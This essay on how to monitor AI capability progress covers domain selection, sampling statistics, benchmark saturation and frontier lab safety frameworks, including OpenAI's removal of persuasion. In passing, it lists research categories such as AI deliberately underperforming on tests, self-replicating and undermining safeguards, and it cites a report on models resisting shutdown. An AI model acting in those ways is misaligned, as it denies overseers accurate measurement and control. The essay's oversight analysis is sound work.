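Tracking four domains instead of one removes more than half the error, and adding more after that helps less. But Epoch AI's figure measures how similarly benchmarks rank models, and yearly gains may be much less correlated. If yearly gains had a correlation of 0.3, eight domains would be equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and the typical error would be 0.23.

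Some pairs of real domains are more correlated than others, so it matters which ones a monitor adds. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculates effective numbers with a different formula, based on how evenly the variation in scores is spread over principal components. That formula would give 2.0 rather than 1.4 for the 15 domains above, so the results aren't directly comparable. In *BenchScope*, the six benchmarks on a public leaderboard had an effective number of about 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, changed this by less than 0.02, but removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30. The 14 subjects within MMLU-Pro had an effective number of only 1.1, so a monitor that already tests biology and economics this way would gain almost nothing by adding chemistry.

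Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found similar overlap among 54 benchmarks run with AI agents. They selected benchmarks one at a time for the information each added. Once they had selected 12, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those. Twelve benchmarks may therefore be enough for ranking agents in general, but specialised tests such as FinanceAgent and LabBench were hard to predict from the others, whether or not the tests were difficult. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half the variation in rankings unexplained, and the study covered only eight models from three companies.

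### Catching the fastest domain

If a monitor tracks m of D interchangeable domains, each domain is equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance that the fastest is untracked is:

chance of a miss = 1 − m/D

Tracking 8 of 20 domains leaves a 60% chance of missing the fastest-moving one. Reducing that chance to 10% would require tracking 18. Correlation between domains doesn't change these figures, because shared progress lifts every domain by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

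Correlation does affect how far ahead the fastest domain is. With r at 0.68, the domain-specific part of each gain has a standard deviation of √0.32, or about 0.57, of the whole gain's. If these parts are normally distributed, the largest of 20 averages 1.87 of their standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 8 averages 1.42. Multiplying the difference of about 0.44 by 0.57 gives an expected gap of 0.25 standard deviations of the whole gain between the fastest domain and the fastest tracked one. That average includes the 40% of cases where the monitor tracks the fastest domain and the gap is zero. When the monitor misses it, the average gap is 0.42.

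If the standard deviation of a domain's yearly gain were 10 points, a typical miss would hide a lead of only about 4 points. But this assumes normal distributions, which make extreme leads very rare. If the domain-specific parts instead follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, so that most are small and a few are large, the expected gap doubles to 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.83 when the monitor misses the fastest domain. Distributions with heavier tails can produce much larger gaps. How serious a miss is depends heavily on how common extreme surges are, and a monitor can't learn that from the domains' average correlation.

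The chance of a miss also depends on whether all domains are equally likely to be the fastest. If a monitor knows enough about AI to choose eight domains that are each twice as likely as the others to be the fastest, the chance of a miss falls from 60% to 43%. If it chooses eight domains because good tests for them already exist, and each is half as likely as the others to be the fastest, the chance rises to 75%. A miss is less likely if catching any one of several surges is enough. A monitor that tracks eight random domains out of 20 has a 19% chance of missing all of the three fastest.

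A monitor could also spread 240 pass-or-fail tasks over 20 domains, with 12 in each, instead of over eight domains with 30 in each. If AI passes about half the tasks and the monitor draws new ones every year, the typical error in a domain's yearly change rises from 13 points to 20. A jump of 50 points would usually still stand out, but even with no real progress, at least one of the 20 domains would appear to jump that much in about one year in five.

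Shi and colleagues provide some support for using small tests. They found that three representative tasks per benchmark ranked agents almost as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.92, but only 0.75 for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with more varied tasks. Ranking very different models is also easier than measuring one year's progress, so three tasks would probably be too few for most monitors.

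### Dividing tests between groups of tasks

After choosing its domains, a monitor has to decide how many tests to give each one. In stratified sampling, it draws some tasks from each domain, or stratum, and weights each domain's average by that domain's share of all the tasks.

*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes Neyman allocation, which assigns tests to each stratum in proportion to its size (N) multiplied by the standard deviation of its results (S). Strata that are large or have widely varying results therefore get more tests.

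Suppose one stratum has 60 routine office tasks, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and another has 40 research tasks, with a standard deviation of 20. Multiplying the number of tasks by the standard deviation (N × S) gives 300 for the office tasks and 800 for the research tasks. If we divide 22 tests in proportion to these products, the office tasks get 22 × 300/1,100 = 6 and the research tasks get 16.

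| Way of sharing 22 tests | Office tasks | Research tasks | Typical error in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 13 | 9 | 2.5 points |
| Equally | 11 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Neyman allocation | 6 | 16 | 1.9 points |

Allocating tests in proportion to stratum size would take about 32 tests to match the accuracy that Neyman allocation achieves with 22. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows why Neyman allocation works. Each extra test in a stratum reduces the squared error by less than the one before, so the allocation is best when another test would reduce it equally in every stratum. With 6 office tests and 16 research tests, the office tasks contribute (0.6 × 5)²/6 to the squared error and the research tasks contribute (0.4 × 20)²/16. Both contributions are then falling at a rate of 0.25 per extra test.

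The monitor must know the standard deviations before applying the formula. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which estimates from a small pilot made Neyman allocation less efficient than balanced allocation. Suppose the research tasks in a pilot happened to have similar scores, giving an estimated standard deviation of 2 instead of 20. Research tasks would then get only 5 of the 22 tests, and the typical error would rise to 3.4 points, higher than if the tests were shared equally. *TS-Neyman* proposes updating the estimates after each test and continuing to sample strata whose variation is still uncertain.

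The savings can be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small language model to estimate how much a larger one's results would vary within each stratum. This reduced the squared error to about 84% of that from uniform random sampling, compared with 91% for equal or proportional allocation. Knowing the true variation would have reduced it only to 83%.

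Neyman allocation improves the estimate of the average, but it doesn't help to catch one fast-moving task. If each of the 100 tasks is equally likely to be the one that surges, 22 tests have a 78% chance of missing it, however the monitor divides them. Neyman allocation raises the chance of missing a surging office task from 78% to 90%, because it tests 6 office tasks instead of 13. A monitor that wants early warning should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every stratum, including those where results have varied little in the past.

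### Estimating what the frame leaves out

The fastest domain may not be in the frame. A monitor with a steady supply of reports about what AI is doing can use Good-Turing estimation to judge how much the frame leaves out. If it sorts 300 reports into categories and 12 of those categories appear only once, it can expect about 12/300, or 4%, of the next reports to fall in categories it hasn't seen.

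To see why, imagine setting aside each report in turn and checking whether any of the other 299 belongs to the same category. For 12 of the 300 reports, none would. Each of those 12 would have been the first seen in its category, so the next report has roughly a 4% chance of belonging to a new category too. Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

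The estimate is rough with only 300 reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, for any mix of categories, that an estimate from 300 reports has at least a 95% chance of being within about 30 percentage points of the true figure. With 3,000 reports, the margin narrows to about 9 points. The error is usually much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a monitor shouldn't treat 4% as exact.

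The method also assumes that the reports are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. News reports aren't independent when fifty articles describe the same new capability. A category that should have counted once then looks common, which makes the estimate too low. The source also changes as AI progresses, since last year's reports can't include things that AI only learned to do this year.

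Broad categories can make a frame look more complete than it is. If a monitor files everything under "coding", "writing" or "science", no category will appear only once and the estimate will be zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same problem in data from wearable sensors. When they divided 14 physical activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 categories, and a larger share of the data fell in categories with few examples. They also found that about 95% of 275 hospital admissions fell in categories with fewer than five cases. A monitor could similarly count how many of its reports concern domains with too little data to show a trend.

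Many categories can be missing even if they account for only a small share of reports. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for their number. If 12 categories appear once and 8 appear twice, it gives 12²/(2 × 8) = 9 unseen categories. If the monitor has found 50 categories in all and tracks 20 of them, and each is equally likely to be the fastest, its chance of missing the fastest is 60%. Including the nine unseen categories, with the same likelihood, raises that to 66%. This estimate still leaves out capabilities that never appear in any report, such as those people use in secret.

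### Three ways to miss a domain

A monitor can miss progress in a domain because nobody has built a test or other regular measurement for it, or because the existing one has been withdrawn or has saturated.

Probably no instrument existed to measure AI's progress in decompiling commercial video games. Decompiling a game means reconstructing its source code from the finished program, which hobbyists do to modify the game or run it on new machines. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that this used to take several people years for a moderately sized game. By October 2026, AI had made the work so much easier that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced it was closing. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that one developer used AI agents to rebuild the code of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and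 that 83% of its functions matched the original byte for byte. The administrator of decomp.dev still thought that AI needed guidance and code review, and complained that many AI-made versions barely worked.

No AI capability index appears to have tracked game decompilation. The closest thing to an indicator was decomp.dev, which dates from 2024 and displayed each project's progress, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. But its progress bars combined human and AI work, and the administrator could no longer track which projects people were leading. A sudden rise in completed games would have been a useful warning, even though it couldn't show how much AI had contributed.

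Researchers did have tests of related abilities. In MirrorCode, AI has to rebuild programs without seeing their source code. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced preliminary results in April, six months before decomp.dev closed. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The 25 programs include compression and cryptography tools, but Epoch AI lists no games among their types. Another benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests the analysis of compiled programs more directly. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench's challenges on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*.

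Anyone following these benchmarks had good reason to check on game decompilation. But the scores alone couldn't show that hobbyists had started using AI for it on a large scale, or that the results would disrupt their community. Someone whose software domain covered only bug fixing would have had even less warning.

Progress can also go unseen after an organisation stops tracking a domain, as when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework's list of tracked capabilities. People who relied on the results can at least see that no new ones are appearing. If the test is still available, another monitor can keep running it.

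Saturation is easier to overlook because new results keep arriving. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% a few days later, a difference of less than one problem. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

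The test changed during those 14 months. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens to work with, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes make the two scores less comparable, but errors in 19 of the 50 problems can't account for most of a rise of more than 90 points.

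Those errors also show that a test can saturate well below 100%. Before the corrections, a model that solved every problem correctly might have lost marks on as many as 19 of the 50. Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. If scores level off at 65%, a monitor should check whether the remaining tasks are broken before concluding that AI has stopped improving.

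AI models can still improve at mathematics in ways that Tier 4 can't measure. Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer test that requires complete, computer-checkable proofs of open problems. A monitor could switch to that test after running both tests on some of the same models.

Several benchmarks can saturate at once. OpenAI announced that Astra had also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. If a monitor tracking eight domains had relied on these two tests and Tier 4 to cover three of them, it could have measured further progress in only five. If the next big advance were equally likely to occur in any of 20 domains, the monitor's chance of missing it would have risen from 60% to 75%.

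## Choosing domains by threat model or by broad coverage

A monitor that can test only a few domains can start from the harms it wants to prevent and test the abilities that would make them more likely. Or it can start from a list of abilities and test a little of everything, including abilities nobody has linked to a harm. The big AI laboratories mostly start from harms. OpenAI has published several versions of its list of dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can see which ones it watched and which it stopped watching.

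### From a harm to an indicator

To choose domains by threat model, the monitor names a harm, traces the path to it, finds the step that AI could make easier, and builds an indicator for the ability involved. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes much the same procedure. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines its "critical capability levels" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

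OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the path to a biological attack by a small group with little expertise into five stages, from the first idea to the release. The monitor has to ask which stage currently stops such groups. In a made-up example, a group has an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages but only a 1% chance at the fifth, which takes practical laboratory skill. Its overall chance of success is about 0.4%. An AI that made one of the easier stages certain would raise this only to about 0.5%, but an AI that raised the hard stage to 50% would raise it to about 20%. The ability to supply the missing laboratory skill is therefore the capability to measure.

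OpenAI does this with questions written by experts, about tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training to create a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have reached the threshold. It can then order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. If the model is at High, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

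All this depends on finding the right bottleneck. If these groups' real obstacle is getting materials, a model could become excellent at giving laboratory advice without adding much risk. OpenAI partly allows for this by also testing whether models can use relevant tools directly.

For broad coverage, the monitor starts with a taxonomy, such as a list of cognitive abilities, and includes at least a few tests for each category. It runs them all on each new generation of AI and investigates any unusual rise in scores. With this approach, nobody has to explain beforehand why it would matter if AI suddenly got better at mediating disputes or composing music.

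### OpenAI's five criteria

The 2025 framework has two lists. One is the "tracked categories". OpenAI prepares safeguards for these and measures them whenever it plans to release a model that might reach a threshold. To get on this list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from frontier AI to a severe harm |
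| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it |

OpenAI put three capabilities on the tracked list: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

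The second list, "research categories", is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. It has five entries: working autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping to create nuclear or radiological threats. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these capabilities, and to share summaries of its findings where it can.

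The nuclear entry shows how the second criterion can exclude a capability from tracking because it is hard to test. OpenAI had tracked nuclear and radiological threats since 2023, but moved them to the research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That is an understandable reason for not setting a test, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the capability is. Most sets of AI indicators similarly favour what is easy to measure. Capabilities on the research list at least remain under consideration, whereas persuasion, which OpenAI had also tracked, went on neither list.

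### How OpenAI came to drop persuasion

OpenAI initially took persuasion seriously. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate, Madry named "individualized persuasion" as one of the company's four priority areas of catastrophic risk. Sam Altman, its chief executive, expected AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

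OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, with four levels of risk for each. A model's persuasion risk was "medium" if it was as persuasive as typical human-written content or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, "high" if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI noted that capabilities in different domains may improve at different rates, so a rise in any one category was enough to trigger its commitments.

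By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. That month, the company removed the category from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and don't fit the framework's criteria, which rest on its definition of severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would continue to study how persuasive its models were, but it no longer promised to test this before each release.

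Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions from outside the company. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to some people, such as children or people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies tend to give a risk lower priority just as AI gets close to posing it. An anonymous safety researcher defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

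OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing a model even if it writes persuasive essays. It is much harder to cause thousands of deaths with a persuasive chatbot than with a biological weapon, though a stolen election might be just as difficult to undo. But a company can stop using a capability to decide on releases and still publish regular measurements of it. OpenAI's framework tied measurement to release decisions, so when the company dropped the threshold for persuasion, the public lost the measurements too.

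### What persuasion was doing meanwhile

Other researchers were measuring persuasion at the time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between participants the model tried to persuade and a control group.

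The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the 27 March 2025 version moved them by 11.8, an increase of more than a third in under eight months. Nineteen days after that second version, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Keeping the category might not have raised an alarm, because both versions could have counted as medium on OpenAI's four-level scale, but plotting the scores would have shown the rise.

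The two versions were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after a model has learned from its main body of text. Size mattered less than post-training. Across all models, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion, but there was no reliable link among models that the big laboratories had post-trained in their own ways. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive than its March version. A monitor that inferred persuasiveness from the size of the leading models would have ranked them wrongly.

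Small models could catch up too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the first model's replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Telling models to pack their arguments with information made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, while giving them personal information about the participant added less than half a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

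These were paid participants reporting their opinions in a survey, which is very different from changing how people vote. However, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o.

By 2026 AI was better at persuading people in text-based dialogue than the best people researchers could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with opponents who included world champions in competitive debating. The debaters chose the issues by vote, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

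| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

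Much of AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was held to human speed and length. The lead might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, and repeat measurements need to keep reply length and speed the same.

AI had clearly passed the medium level in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which meant persuading as well as an ordinary person. Nobody can tell from these experiments whether it had reached the high level, because OpenAI never turned "country-wide change agent" into a test. The 2026 experiments measured persuasive ability to within about 1.5 points, but the link from that ability to severe harm is still hard to measure.

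### Manipulation in the current frameworks

Google's first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added "harmful manipulation". Google told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

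Regulation then brought the subject back at OpenAI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the Code must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, covering the same four risks, to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI.

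But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought manipulation back in a weaker form. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI's original framework still applies to the risks the company considers most serious.

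| Risk | OpenAI, 2025 framework | OpenAI, 2026 framework | Google | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tiers | Critical level | Two thresholds | Always assessed |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tiers | Critical level | No threshold | Always assessed |
| Manipulation | Removed | Named, no tiers | Exploratory critical level | No threshold | Always assessed |
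| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Under loss of control | Two critical levels | Threshold | Not one of the four |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Research list | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Lower "tracked" level | Threshold | Always assessed |

The Anthropic column comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. A company may still test a domain that has no threshold, but no result there triggers the policy's measures. Anthropic's research threshold covers AI and any other field where very fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Its current tests would therefore not cover a sudden advance in automated energy research, although the policy would.

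The frameworks agree on weapons and differ most on manipulation, although the companies that wrote them have access to much the same evidence. Someone who relied on a single company's list in 2025 could have concluded that persuasion was or wasn't worth tracking, depending on the company.

### A threshold that led to action

OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity since 2023, and the tracking proved useful in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that tests over a few days showed large advances in Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical, and announced this the following day.

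A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. It also said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

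OpenAI could act quickly because it had decided years earlier what to look for. It ran the tests during development, so it found the jump before the public had access to the model.

The exact wording of the threshold also mattered. In 2023, the first route to Critical required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version changed this to many critical systems, which a real model might plausibly do. The framework calls for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had concluded only that it couldn't rule Critical out. It paused some activities rather than all work on Astra. A threshold makes a decision much more likely, but it leaves the company a lot of freedom over what to decide.

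Some thresholds are also too vague to work this well. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since April 2026 and admits that it has been hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, but said the judgment relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

### What each approach can miss

The best argument for threat models is that they connect a measurement to a decision. Astra's test results set off security measures within days. By contrast, when AI beat champion debaters, OpenAI's new framework had no manipulation tier for that result to reach. Broad coverage usually produces results like the debate one, which nobody has agreed in advance to act on. A chart showing that AI has become much better at reading emotions would be another example.

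Threat models can only cover harms that somebody has imagined, and a framework's definition of severe harm excludes some of those. OpenAI's 2026 framework counts single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the 2025 framework's, so many more capabilities could plausibly meet it. The AI-assisted rebuilding of video games that led decomp.dev to close would meet neither framework's threshold, so nobody using a framework of this kind would have monitored for it.

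OpenAI's 2023 framework described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a permanent search for "unknown unknowns". As part of this search, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten people who submitted the best ideas about catastrophic misuse. This was a cheap way to collect threats that OpenAI's own staff hadn't thought of. But because it asked people to imagine harms, it was unlikely to turn up an ability that was improving quickly for reasons nobody yet found alarming. The 2025 framework doesn't mention the search and relies instead on periodic reviews of the tracked categories.

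Broad coverage has the advantage here because the monitor doesn't need to know what a result will mean. If persuasion had been one of 15 strata, it could have stayed on the list in April 2025 without anyone having to show that it might kill thousands of people. The monitor would have seen scores rise and could have debated the consequences later.

The drawback is that each stratum gets very little testing. Persuasion is an extreme case because it needs human participants. The 2026 experiments used roughly 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. With a tenth as many conversations throughout, the margin of error on AI's lead would grow from about 1.5 points to nearly 5. The smaller sample would be enough to show AI's lead over ordinary people, but not to detect a change as small as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

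### A deep core and a rule for promotion

The two approaches work better together. A monitoring team can thoroughly test a few domains for which it has good threat models, test everything else lightly, and decide in advance what result would move a domain from light to thorough testing.

The EU Code has roughly this structure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how companies have to look for risks beyond the four specified ones, working from broad types that include risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also has companies run lighter evaluations at set points, such as after a certain amount of training. If the results or later incidents are concerning, the company widens or deepens its assessment. Companies choose the evaluation points themselves and have to justify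 them, so how well this works depends heavily on which points they choose.

Google uses a similar filter. When it updates a model, it uses general benchmarks and other features to decide whether to repeat its full assessment of dangerous capabilities. This saves effort, but it could miss a change in one domain if that change barely affects general scores. The GPT-4o result suggests that post-training alone can greatly change how persuasive a model is, so a light test of persuasion itself would be safer.

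A developer can lower a domain's priority without dropping it, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it replaced its policy's threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint". A model that reached the checkpoint would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, but Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations. OpenAI could have done something similar with persuasion.

To estimate what light coverage can achieve, suppose a monitor can run 240 pass-or-fail tasks a year. It gives 60 to each of three core domains and five to each of 12 others. It draws new tasks every year and investigates any of the 12 where AI passes at least three more tasks than the year before.

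| Real change in AI's success rate | Chance that the monitor investigates |
|---|---|
| None (50% in both years) | 5% |
| From 20% to 60% | 38% |
| From 20% to 80% | 68% |
| From 10% to 90% | 93% |

Five tasks will catch most enormous jumps but miss many large ones. False alarms would add little work. With 12 domains and no real change in any of them, the monitor would have about two false alarms every three years. Checking each one with 30 new tasks, run on both this year's and last year's best models, would add an average of about 20 tasks a year. A domain would join the core only if this second test confirmed the jump.

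The monitor also needs a rule for slower progress, because an ability that improves by 15 points every year may never set off the alarm. It could promote any domain in which AI overtakes skilled people, however slowly. Persuasion would have qualified by June 2026 at the latest. Promotion should then set a deadline for tracing possible harms and choosing a threshold, which is the work that makes threat models useful. OpenAI's rule for its research categories is much looser. Its internal safety group periodically reviews the findings and judges whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change, without fixing in advance what result would be enough.

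Someone also has to be responsible for applying the rule. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter complained that staff at the EU's AI Office were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier, and recommended a dedicated foresight unit. A small monitor could give one person the task and the authority to order a follow-up test.

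There should also be a rule for removing a domain from the core. A monitor could be required to publish a final measurement, explain which criterion the domain no longer meets, and keep a light test running. For persuasion, the light test could have been a small experiment with each major model. These requirements would lessen Bogen's worry that risks lose priority just as AI gets close to posing them.

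## The pull toward domains that can be scored automatically

Measuring persuasion takes thousands of conversations with paid participants, while a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem in a fraction of a second. For the price of one domain that needs human graders, a monitor can follow several that are automatically scorable, meaning that a program can grade the work against a known answer or test. This encourages the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest even when the thing sought is elsewhere. Monitors that each reasonably choose automatically scorable domains will share the same gaps, so they can't rely on one another to fill them.

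### How benchmarks and training reinforce each other

Automatic scoring also helps developers improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what AI still lacks. Its paper *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* explains that researchers can more easily create a reliable reward for training when answers are easy to check. AISI found that AI matches human experts in some easily checked domains, such as mathematics and coding, but lags on tasks that are hard to verify, such as judgements of taste and strategic decisions whose consequences take years to appear.

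Suppose researchers publish a coding benchmark. Developers train models on similar tasks, scores rise, and the benchmark saturates. Researchers then write a harder one, because many people now want to know how good AI is at coding. They already have software for running and grading such tasks, so this is much easier than building the first benchmark for mediating disputes.

Domains that are hard to test can remain without benchmarks. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Ehud Reiter, who studies how AI could support patients, writes that few people are interested in benchmarks for emotional sensitivity. As a result, people treat the ability as less important, which further reduces interest in building benchmarks for it. Reiter had tried and failed to get support for one. Yet Reiter believed, from the reports of people using AI with patients, that emotional sensitivity had noticeably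 improved with GPT-4.5. If so, AI had improved in a domain that the standard benchmarks didn't cover.

Some people want to use the loop deliberately. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that AI companies speed up their own research by automating "number-go-up" tasks, whose results are numerical and easy to verify, and that safety researchers should build more benchmarks so that AI improves at their work just as quickly. This can be very effective. When Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in models, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. But frmsaul concedes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

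### What existing benchmarks cover

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on how researchers score benchmarks. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for the paper, drawn from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it at least partly | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a known answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
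| Partial credit against a known answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| AI judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Only about eight of the 445 benchmarks relied entirely on human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available data. Choosing tasks for convenience can distort results even within mathematics. Bean and colleagues point out that calculator-free exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

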